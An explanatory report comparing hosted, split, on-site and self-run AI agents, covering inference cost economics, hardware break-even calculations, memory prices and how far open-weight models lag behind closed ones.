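# Will Capable AI Agents Be Rented from Providers or Owned and Run by Users?

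## What does it mean to rent or to own an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes a series of actions through tools, such as a browser, a payment account or a robot arm. An agent asked to find a cheaper internet contract can read the current bill, look up rival offers, fill in the form and ask for approval before committing to anything. In September 2026, Meta released Muse and OpenAI released Dots, which are consumer agents that run on computers in the cloud. Other people run agents at home on a laptop or small desktop machine, using free software and a downloaded model. The choice between these arrangements affects what an agent costs, where its user's data goes and who can step in when something goes wrong.

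In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) compares the present with the age of mainframes, when people reached a large central computer through terminals that could do little on their own. Personal computers later moved the computing onto people's desks, and Ahn expects AI to partly follow. Companies would still train the core models centrally, while the part that adapts to a person's habits would sit on that person's device. This split is possible because an agent has several layers, which different people can hold.

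### The layers of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in and produces text, images or sound. The model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and companies that sell it usually charge by the token.

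The result of each calculation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers set when the model's developer trained it. The weights are stored as files that cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps these files private. Open weights are files that anyone may download under a licence, in which the developer sets the conditions for using them. Some licences, such as Apache 2.0, allow almost any use. Meta's licence for its Llama models is stricter and requires a company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for separate permission.

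The second layer is hardware, and its main limit is usually memory. A model with 30 billion weights needs 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is more than most home computers can spare. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely, and at half a byte each the same model needs about 15 gigabytes. Many newer models also use only a small share of their weights for each token, which makes them faster. *AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that with both techniques, models of up to 30 billion weights can run on consumer devices with 24 gigabytes of memory. The alternative is to use hardware in a data centre, which many customers share and which usually costs less per token.

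A model by itself only produces output, which the agent software turns into action. The software sends the model the task and a list of available tools, carries out any tool call in the reply, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. In one coding task that Pham and colleagues recorded on an Apple laptop, the agent called its model more than 30 times in about ten minutes, with terminal commands in between.

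The weights normally stay the same while an agent works, so anything it learns about its user has to be stored separately, in its memory. This holds notes, preferences and past conversations, which the software gives to the model when they look relevant. OpenClaw, a free agent program that people install themselves, keeps its memory as ordinary files in a folder, while Muse keeps its memory in the cloud. After a year of use, memory may be the layer that a user would find hardest to replace.

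Finally, an agent acts on the world through accounts and credentials, such as an email login or a payment card. These often involve yet another company. When people give Muse their passwords, Meta stores them on the agent's cloud machine (Meta, 2026), but payments can go through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that issues single-use card numbers. Dots can sign in to websites through OpenAI's password manager or an independent one, 1Password, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). An agent can also have its own accounts, and OpenAI plans to give Dots email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). A user who lends the agent an existing mailbox keeps it when the subscription ends, but would presumably lose an address that came with the subscription.

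### Renting one layer and owning another

Companies already sell the layers separately. OpenAI offers developers a managed version of its Codex agent software, in which OpenAI runs the loop and recovers the work after a crash. The sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent's commands run, can be OpenAI's or the customer's. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work gives ordinary users a similar choice on desktop computers, where they can run each new task locally or in the cloud. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* notes, however, that users could not move a local task to the cloud.

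In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026), two engineers at an American national laboratory, built an agent that runs simulations of the electricity grid. They wrote procedures for the agent to follow and a small server that exposed 21 functions of a Siemens simulation program. They then connected these to two rented pairings of model and agent software, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's agent toolkit and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. Both pairings completed the test studies. This was a proof of concept without systematic repeat runs, so it cannot rank the two, but it shows that an organisation can keep its tools and procedures while it changes the model and the software around them. For real grid data, which is confidential, Etingov and Biswas think a model on the utility's own premises may be preferable,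 even if it reasons less well.

An agent can also run in one place and act in another. *Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) gives the example of a reporting agent that processes files on a workstation, calls a hosted model to write the report and submits it through an app on the user's phone. Dots can work directly on their owner's laptop, with permission. An agent that rearranges files on someone's own computer may therefore be rented in every other respect.

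### Five arrangements

Each of the five layers has several possible holders, so they can be combined in many ways. Most products on sale in December 2026 are close to one of five combinations.

A hosted agent is one whose model and software both run on a provider's machines. OpenAI's Dots are the clearest example. Each runs on GPT-6 Astra, a closed OpenAI model, has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps (Riley, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). At first, people with personal accounts needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the agents used a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people used them. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to its Plus tier, which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026).

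Meta's agent, Muse, is free for most uses. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta gives each user a "dedicated" virtual machine, a sealed-off share of a larger server that behaves like a separate computer. No one else shares the user's machine, but it runs on Meta's infrastructure, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) points out. Meta has also announced a version that would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. Meta would keep the hardware, the model and the software, but only the user could open the memory.

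In a split agent, such as OpenClaw with a rented model, the software runs on the user's machine and the model belongs to someone else. The user installs OpenClaw on a laptop, or on a small rented server that stays on all night, and connects it to a model they already pay for. The user keeps the memory and credentials and is responsible for keeping the program secure, which matters because OpenClaw has had serious security faults. But every call to the model sends part of the memory to the host, the company whose machines run the model.

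A customer can also rent an open model from a hosting company. Firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI load open weights onto their own servers and sell inference by the token. Alibaba's Qwen models and those of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, are common choices. Day to day, this is much like renting a closed model, and OpenClaw can connect to either. But it is easier to leave, because several hosts can offer the same weights, and a customer with enough hardware can download them and stop renting.

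An on-site closed model reverses that position, because the hardware is in the customer's building but the developer still owns the weights. Google has offered its Gemini models this way since 2025 through Google Distributed Cloud, a line of servers for organisations such as banks and government agencies that cannot send their data outside. Encryption built into the chips protects the weights while they are in use, so the customer can run the model but not copy it.

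The user of a self-run agent controls all of its weights, software and hardware. Changing the model that OpenClaw calls is enough to turn it from a split agent into a self-run one. On a Windows PC with an NVIDIA graphics card of at least 24 gigabytes, OpenClaw's installer can download and set up a suitable model with around 30 billion weights. For cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes, NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends using OpenClaw with a Qwen model with 9 billion weights or a version of Google's Gemma with 12 billion. For cards with 6 to 8 gigabytes, it recommends a Qwen model with 4 billion. Businesses can run their own agents too. In a demonstration by the chip maker Intel, an agent on a single PC handled the paperwork after a sale, reading contracts across six documents that never left the device. It used Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, which also rents out Muse.

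### Why downloading the weights is not enough

Someone who downloads a model gets a copy of its files and a licence to use them, which is not the same as owning an agent. The licence may forbid certain uses. The developer usually withholds the training data, so the user can adjust the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. The user also depends on the developer's willingness to publish better versions.

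The files also do nothing until someone supplies the other layers. A person who downloads a Qwen model and runs it on a rented server still depends on the server's owner. Nobody owns the accounts layer outright under any of the five arrangements. Even a fully self-run agent acts through accounts on other people's systems, so a bank can close its payment account and a shop can refuse orders placed by a program.

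### Ownership as the right to decide what the contract leaves open

Economists define ownership in a way that suits AI agents better than the everyday definition. No contract can cover every situation, so somebody has to decide in the cases it leaves out. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) calls the power to make these decisions residual rights of control, and defines owning an asset as having those rights. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) emphasizes one of them, the right to exclude other people from the asset, and works out how it affects effort. People have less reason to put work into an asset if its owner can later shut them out. Ownership therefore does the most good when it belongs to the people whose effort matters most and is hardest to write into a contract.

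Suppose a bookkeeper rents an agent to chase unpaid invoices, under a contract that sets a monthly price and a level of service. Over six months, the bookkeeper teaches the agent which clients need a gentle reminder and which respond only to a deadline. Then the provider replaces the model with a newer one that writes curt letters. The contract has no clause about tone, and the provider holds the weights, so the provider decides whether to keep the old model available. If the bookkeeper had run the agent on downloaded weights, the old model would have kept writing the letters until the bookkeeper chose to change it. Many providers' contracts do cover such changes, but with a term that lets the provider alter the service, which leaves the bookkeeper no better off.

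Hart and Moore's argument can support a division in which the user holds the agent's memory and the developer holds the model's weights, and a split agent comes close to this. A bookkeeper who might lose the agent's memory has less reason to spend time teaching it, so the user has a case for owning that memory. But the developer's work on improving the model is just as hard to specify in a contract, and a developer that could not control its weights might do less of that work.

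In the table, "user" means the person or organisation for whom the agent works.

| Arrangement | Weights | Hardware | Agent software | Memory | Accounts and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent (Dots, Muse) | Developer | Provider | Provider | On the provider's machines | Mostly the user's accounts; credentials with the provider or a password or payment service |
| Split agent (OpenClaw with a rented model) | Developer | Host for the model; user for the rest | User | User, with parts going to the host at each call | User |
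| Open model from a hosting company (Qwen on Together AI) | Open to anyone; the host runs a copy | Host for the model | Usually the user | Wherever the agent software runs | Usually the user |
| On-site closed model (Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud) | Developer, sealed on the user's site | On the user's site, bought or leased | User or developer, depending on the contract | User | User |
| Self-run agent (OpenClaw with a downloaded model) | User, as a copy under licence | User | User | User | User, through accounts at banks, shops and other services |

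## Why is shared hardware cheaper, and when does buying your own pay?

Keeping the right to an unchanged agent costs money, mostly for hardware. Hosts spread that cost by processing many users' requests together. On the same data-centre chip, a small model can cost about 30 times as much per token with one user as with 64. Hosts also keep their machines busy for more of the day. Anyone who buys a machine needs enough work for it to offset both advantages.

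### One reading of the weights for many users

To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. If a model has 8 billion weights at two bytes each, the chip must read 16 gigabytes for every token. The arithmetic takes far less time, so a chip with a single user spends most of its time waiting for memory. With batching, the chip works on several requests together, applying each weight to all of them before it fetches the next. Each pass through the model, or step, produces one token for every user in the batch, so they all share a single read of the weights.

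They cannot share everything. The chip does separate arithmetic for each user, with about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every weight the model uses. It also reads each user's context, the model's stored record of the text so far, which grows with every token. For a batch of B users, a step takes roughly the larger of these two times:

- Arithmetic: 2 × B × active weights ÷ operations per second
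- Memory: (bytes of weights read + B × bytes of context per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second. Only the larger time counts, because the chip can read and calculate at once. One step gives B tokens, so:

Cost per token = price of the hardware per second × step time ÷ (B × utilisation)

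Utilisation is the share of time that hardware spends on useful work. In *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, an article on the website of the American insurer GEICO, Patil gives the example of a chip at 25% utilisation, whose tokens cost about four times as much as those of a fully busy one.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the step time to find the most economical batch size. While the memory time is longer than the arithmetic time, adding a user barely lengthens the step and lowers the cost per user. Once the arithmetic time catches up, extra users lengthen the step and save nothing. Erdil estimates that an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, can in practice do about 700 trillion 16-bit operations and read about 2.5 terabytes from memory each second. With short contexts, the two times become equal at about 280 users.

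### A dense model and a mixture of experts

Suppose a host rents an H100 for $2 an hour, the price Erdil assumes, and keeps it fully busy. Each user has a context of 2,000 tokens. The host first loads Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, meaning it uses all 8 billion of its weights for every token. Each context takes up about 0.26 gigabytes. With one user, the chip reads 16.3 gigabytes per step, which takes 6.6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.02 milliseconds. A million tokens then cost $3.65. With 64 users, the chip reads the same 16 gigabytes of weights plus 17 gigabytes of context. The step takes twice as long, so each user gets about 76 tokens per second instead of 152, but a million tokens cost only 11 cents.

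The host then tries Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to groups called experts, and each token uses only 8 of the 128 experts in every layer, or about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion weights in all. A lone user's chip therefore reads 6 gigabytes of weights per token instead of 60. But other users' tokens use other experts, so serving them together means reading more of the weights. Erdil calculates that a batch of B users reads a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)^B of the expert weights, if each token uses one in s of the experts and the choices are independent. Here s is 16, so a batch of eight reads about 13 billion weights in total, and a batch of 64 reads nearly all 30 billion.

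| Users in the batch | Dense model: step time | Dense model: cost per million tokens | Mixture of experts: step time | Mixture of experts: cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 ms | $3.65 | 2.5 ms | $1.39 |
| 8 | 7.3 ms | $0.51 | 11 ms | $0.76 |
| 64 | 13 ms | $0.11 | 29 ms | $0.25 |

Going from one user to eight cuts the dense model's cost by 86% but the mixture of experts' cost by only 45%, which seems to favor the mixture for someone who runs a model alone. That person still has to buy 60 gigabytes of memory for the whole model, because the next token could need any of the experts. A host can share the same amount of memory among 64 users.

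Free programs such as llama.cpp partly get around this by keeping the most frequently used experts on the graphics card and the others in the computer's ordinary memory, as *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) describes. Ordinary memory is slower, so it limits the speed whenever a token needs an expert stored there.

Large hosts can also serve well over 64 users at once by spreading the experts over many chips. For DeepSeek-V3, a much bigger mixture-of-experts model, Erdil's most economical arrangement uses 54 H100s and a batch of 247. At that scale the host, too, benefits from the model's small number of active weights, because each token needs less computation.

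### Why long tasks share less

A context of 2,000 tokens suits a short chat, but agents often need far more. Li and colleagues gave agents thirteen engineering studies of electricity networks, and in eight of the first attempts on a local model, a single request exceeded 131,000 tokens. Processing a context that long is expensive, and users with different contexts cannot share the cost.

With 100,000 tokens of context, the 8-billion-weight model would have to read about 13 gigabytes of context per token for each user, on top of the 16 gigabytes of weights. Even if a host could share the weight reads perfectly among users, it would cut the cost of memory reads by only a little more than half. Erdil does a similar calculation for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights. At the same context length, its weights take up 244 gigabytes and the context 36, so sharing could reduce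 the total cost of memory reads by a factor of about eight at most. Reading the context alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

Developers have since found ways to store contexts more compactly. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 60 kilobytes per token of context, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2. This lowers costs for everyone, but it helps hosts most because the weights again make up most of the data read from memory, and a host can use each read of the weights to serve many users.

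### The price of speed

A host can also choose how fast to serve each user. Splitting a model across more chips speeds it up at first, because each chip has a smaller part to read. But the chips must also exchange results several times in every layer, and beyond a certain number of chips, the time this takes makes the model slower.

For Llama 3 70B with one byte per weight, Erdil estimates a top speed of 189 tokens per second, with 24 H100s working for one user. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to about $70 per million tokens. The setup Erdil considers the best balance of speed and cost uses seven chips to serve a batch of 136 requests at 107 tokens per second each, for 27 cents per million tokens. The top speed is therefore 77% faster but costs about 260 times as much per token. The best balance depends on an assumption about how much customers value speed, which Erdil fitted roughly to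 what hosts were selling in 2024. The model is theoretical and assumes that hosts run their hardware very well.

Someone buying a single machine has fewer choices and must pick between a larger model and a faster one. The RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top consumer graphics card, reads its memory at about 1.8 terabytes per second but has only 32 gigabytes of it. Small desktop machines with NVIDIA's GB10 chip have 128 gigabytes but read it at less than a sixth of that speed.

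Speculative decoding helps both kinds of user. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. One reading of the weights can then produce several tokens for the same person, which gives a lone user some of the benefit of a batch. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding doubles the speed of a 405-billion-weight model at a given cost per token.

### Two hours a day, or day and night

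Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much idle time costs by running three open models on H100s at between 1 and 200 requests per second. Each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output. At one request per second, Llama 3.1 8B cost $7.60 per million output tokens. The cost fell to 79 cents at ten requests per second and 37 cents at 25, then levelled off at 31 cents. These figures are higher than those in the table above because Patil used Microsoft's list price of $6.98 an hour. At the lowest cost, users had to wait several seconds for the first token. When 99% of requests had to receive a first token within 0.3 seconds, the lowest cost was 37 cents.

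Even one request per second is more than 86,000 a day. The coding agent that Pham and colleagues recorded made about 30 calls in ten minutes, so two hours of use a day would produce about 360. Someone who rented an H100 around the clock for those calls would pay more than $1,800 per million tokens, if each reply were as long as Patil's. People who run agents at home buy smaller hardware, and this price is a good reason to.

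The RTX 5090 is a fairer example. This example assumes the card lasts three years and generates 100 tokens per second for a lone agent. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, measured a power draw of 353 watts under one typical load and assumed electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. They also measured 889 tokens per second when the card ran a model with 8 billion weights and handled 16 requests at once. They put the card's price at $2,000, but *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Khullar, 2026) reports that it had passed $5,100 in South Korea by August. The table gives the cost of a million output tokens at each price.

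| Use of the card | Output tokens per day | $2,000 card | $5,100 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, two hours a day | 0.7 million | $2.65 | $6.59 |
| One agent, day and night | 8.6 million | $0.33 | $0.66 |
| Sixteen agents, day and night | 77 million | $0.04 | $0.07 |

Running the agent all day cuts the cost per token by a factor of eight to ten, and running 16 agents together cuts it by a further factor of about nine. A user with that much work can get the benefits of batching and high utilisation without a hosting provider. Li and colleagues saw the same effect on a small desktop device, where four agents running at once produced 2.6 times as many tokens as one, for almost the same power.

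Renting a model for an agent also costs more per output token than the advertised output price, because the agent sends the record of its task back to the model at every call. In 693 runs that Li and colleagues logged, 99% of the tokens were input, although the server had already processed 95% of that input and could reuse its work. In January 2026, OpenAI charged 5 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano, a small hosted model. If reused input costs a tenth of the normal price, which is about the discount that Patil reports, an agent with this pattern would cost about $1.12 per million output tokens, including the input.

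Compared with that price, the $2,000 card pays for itself if the agent generates text for about five hours a day, and the $5,100 card at about 13 hours. Renting is therefore better for someone whose agent writes for two hours a day, and buying is probably better for someone whose agent writes all day. These figures exclude labour, the rest of the computer and the time the card needs to read new input. They also apply only if a small model is good enough for the work.

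But an agent that is switched on all day can sit idle for much of it. An assistant that watches an inbox may generate text for only a few minutes between messages, so its costs resemble those of the two-hour user. Agents that write code or search through documents without a break come much closer to the second row of the table. Hosts also offer discounts for steady work that can wait, which they can run as batch jobs when they have spare capacity. Patil puts the usual discount at about 50%.

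### What the break-even studies found

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long hardware takes to pay for itself. The hardware ranges from a $2,000 RTX 5090, which runs a model of around 30 billion weights, to 16 NVIDIA A100 data-centre chips, which cost $240,000 and run the trillion-weight Kimi-K2. The paper describes 54 scenarios, but its results pair nine open models with five closed ones, which makes 45. Break-even times range from 0.3 months, for a small model replacing Claude 4 Opus, to 69.3 months, for Kimi-K2 replacing GPT-5.

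The range depends heavily on assumptions that favor buying. The hardware is assumed to run at full capacity for 160 hours a month, and its price includes only the graphics chips, not the servers around them or anyone's salary. Two-thirds of the tokens are assumed to be output, which raises the bill the buyer avoids, whereas an agent's tokens are mostly input. Pan and colleagues calculate that running Qwen3-30B instead of GPT-5 breaks even in 2.5 months. At a tenth of the use and the $5,100 price, the same calculation gives more than five years.

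Pan and colleagues also compare each open model only with closed ones, but a buyer who is happy with an open model could rent that same model from a hosting company. They find that a $15,000 A100 running Llama 3.3 70B pays for itself in 17.8 months when compared with GPT-5. Erdil reports that Fireworks AI sold an earlier model of the same size for about 90 cents per million tokens in 2024. At that price, the A100 would take almost 13 years to pay for itself.

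Knoop and Holtmann tested three consumer graphics cards in 79 configurations and compared the cost with that of a more realistic alternative, GPT-5 nano, which they consider similar in ability to the open models they ran. A $2,000 RTX 5090 pays for itself in 292 days for a business that uses 30 million tokens a day, but takes about 24 years for one that uses a million. The two-hour user is close to the second case.

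Thirty million tokens a day is about 350 per second around the clock. Knoop and Holtmann describe this as moderate use for a small team or department, but few small teams would keep it up through nights and weekends. Their estimate also assumes short prompts, which cost the least to process, and leaves out labour. At $5,100, breaking even takes about two years instead of 292 days.

Patil faults Pan and colleagues for assuming full utilisation and finds that running your own model can cost more than renting one when traffic is low. At one request per second, Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model that needs two H100s, costs $15.25 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges $15 for the same number of tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is far more capable. At five requests per second, Mixtral's cost falls to $3.16. But Patil, like Pan and colleagues, compares the cost of a small open model with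 the prices of leading closed ones, which weakens the comparison.

### Counting the runs that fail

All these studies price tokens, while a user wants finished work. If a run succeeds with probability p, and the user repeats failed runs until one succeeds, then:

Expected cost of a solved task = cost of a successful run + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × cost of a failed run

Li and colleagues measured this on engineering tasks. Their agents used simulation software to repair, adjust or build models of power converters, the devices that change electricity from one form to another. A separate program checked every result. The local model ran on a small device that drew tens of watts. When asked to build a converter model from a written specification, with a limit of 115,000 output tokens per run, it passed 1 of 48 runs. In 26 of those runs, the agent reached the limit before building anything.

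Doubling the limit raised the local model's passes to 32 in 62 runs. The time per solved task fell from about 70 hours to 5.2 hours, and the output per solved task fell from 5.4 million tokens to 400,000. A hosted model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed all 12 of its runs on the same tasks, using 23 minutes and 29,000 tokens per success. Even with the higher limit, the local model used about 14 times as many tokens, so each token would have to cost about a fourteenth as much to match the host's price per solved task. Part of the gap exists because the local model is weaker, not because of where it ran.

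The gap was smaller on the network studies, where the agent started from an existing simulation. The local model passed 21 of 26 attempts and took 182 minutes per solved task, compared with 86 for the hosted model. If the work can run overnight, the delay may not matter. A buyer can test a model on a few real tasks before choosing the hardware.

### Electricity, labour and the memory shortage

Electricity costs rarely determine whether buying hardware is cheaper than renting it. In Li and colleagues' worst case, with 47 failures for every success, a solved task used 2.3 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 28 cents at American business rates. Running an RTX 5090 all day costs about a dollar in electricity. Knoop and Holtmann advise businesses in western Europe to budget two to two and a half times these amounts.

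Labour can easily cost more. Someone has to install the software, keep it secure and find out why it stopped working. An hour a month at $40 adds $1,440 over three years, which is most of the original price of the card. Li and colleagues consider labour the largest cost of their project, but they don't estimate it. Much of that work went into writing programs to check the agents' results, which a careful customer of a hosted agent might need too. Hosts spread the cost of maintenance over many customers, and a large company can spread it over many employees, but a household cannot.

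Hardware prices have changed the most since the break-even studies. AI data centres have bought so much DRAM, the working memory in computers, that there is now a shortage. TechRadar's *'This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs'* puts the price of laptop memory at nearly six times its pre-shortage level. Graphics cards, which have their own memory, have also become more expensive, and Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, expects little relief.

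Businesses face rising prices too. Server makers have raised prices by up to 45% months after customers signed contracts (Ferreira, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, 2026). NVIDIA's largest customers will pay over 15% more for AI servers from early 2027 (Stanciuc, *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, 2026). The market research firm TrendForce estimates that memory will grow from 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026).

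Hosts therefore pay for the shortage as well, but they get more use out of each gigabyte. In the mixture-of-experts example, 64 users shared about 72 gigabytes, or 1.1 gigabytes each, while a lone user needed 60. If memory prices rise by the same percentage for everyone, the lone user's bill goes up by far more than the bill for each user who shares.

DRAM prices may at least rise more slowly. TrendForce expects contract prices to rise by 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). It expects quarterly increases to slow to between 0 and 5% by the second half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Together, its four quarterly forecasts for 2027 would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of that year than at the start. But industry sources say leading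 manufacturers' supply will shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters (Han, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026).

Most of this comparison does not apply to people who already own a suitable machine. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 for games pays only for electricity when an agent uses it, about 12 cents per million tokens in the example above. Even at two hours a day, running a local model costs that person less than renting a small model.

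### Are subscriptions sold below cost?

Most individuals compare the price of hardware with that of a subscription, which costs the same however much they use it. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 in hardware per million tokens, which gives a rough idea of what a provider might spend on a capable model. At that rate, OpenAI's $20 monthly fee for its cheapest plan with Dots would cover about 18 million tokens. An agent that generates 100 tokens per second would use that many in a month by running about 100 minutes a day. If it ran nonstop, it would cost the provider about $285 a month.

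A provider can therefore make money on light users and lose it on heavy ones. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because subscribers used it more than the company had expected. Always-on agents make such losses more likely, since they can keep working while their users sleep. Altman's decision to release Dots first to people on the more expensive plans is consistent with a concern about these losses.

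Another common argument compares subscriptions with the per-token prices developers pay. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's $15 per million output tokens, $20 a month would buy less than four hours of generation at the same speed. A subscriber who gets more than that gets a discount, but the provider may still profit, because the per-token price can include a large margin. Without the providers' figures for cost and average use, outsiders cannot tell whether a typical subscription loses money.

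If subscriptions are priced below cost, providers will eventually have to raise prices or limit heavy use. A buyer who expects this might accept a longer break-even time on their own hardware. But competition among companies that host the same open models would limit how far prices could rise. In 2024, Erdil found that these companies charged less than twice what they would have paid to rent the chips.

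## How capable are the models that users can run themselves?

Owning hardware only saves money if the models that fit on it can do the work. In early December 2026, the best open-weight models matched closed models that had gone on sale about three months earlier, but they need a data centre to run. The models that fit on one graphics card are much weaker, and for a household or a small firm that matters more than the three-month lag.

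### How to measure a lag in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. It measures each open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model on public sale first scored at least as high.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

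The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so it is lowest on the day of a release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It found a four-month lag on its own index, which also combines many benchmarks. The gap in points was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

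Epoch's rule for catching up is more lenient than Raschka's. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch resamples them many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. Raschka's 93 days don't show that open models have narrowed the gap since May, because the two estimates use different indexes, rules and choices of days.

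### Why private tests show a larger gap

Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. An analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score, usually at steps of five percentage points. The typical gap was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

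The most likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for a public test. Some of the test's questions may end up in the training data, and developers can build thousands of similar exercises. Either will raise the score more than it improves the model at other work. The results suggest that developers of open models do this more than developers of closed models, perhaps because they have fewer paying customers to learn from.

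Some of the gap may come from the testing itself. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where a faulty setup can make a model look worse than it is. Some "private" questions have also reached developers of closed models, which would make their models look better. The 8 to 10 month estimate could therefore be somewhat too high, but CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind when it tested the model in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

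Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, are more optimistic about open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* divides recent history into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the era of agents. The analysts conclude that the time halves with each era, although three eras are few to draw a trend from. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better agent software and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

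All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Developers finish training a model well before they release it, and they keep some to themselves. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. For Claude Fable 5, they suggest a delay of 114 days, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February. Adding that delay to Raschka's 93 days would more than double the lag. Open developers have delays too, which would offset part of this, but Moonshot began renting out K3.1 Pro only 12 days before it published the weights.

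The gap between what closed and open developers have built is therefore probably larger than the published gap. Someone deciding whether to rent or own can mostly ignore the difference, because they can't rent an unreleased model.

### What fits on one machine

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compares the best open models that run on different kinds of hardware. It uses scores from 1 September on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is a different scale from Raschka's. With no limit on hardware, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model. The best open model that could run on a single server scored about 10 points below the best closed model, and the best that could run on a single graphics card scored 23 points below it.

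On those figures, a person with one card loses three points because the best models are closed and another 20 because the best open models don't fit on the card. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI published the weights of every model they sell, that person would probably gain little, because those companies' leading models would be unlikely to fit either.

The gap between open and closed models has since changed quickly. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from one version to the next, so comparisons over time are rough.

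The leading open models are far too large for home hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. Holding that much would take 44 RTX 5090 cards or 11 of the small desktop machines with 128 gigabytes, not counting memory for the agent's context. A typical data-centre server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, less than half of what the model needs.

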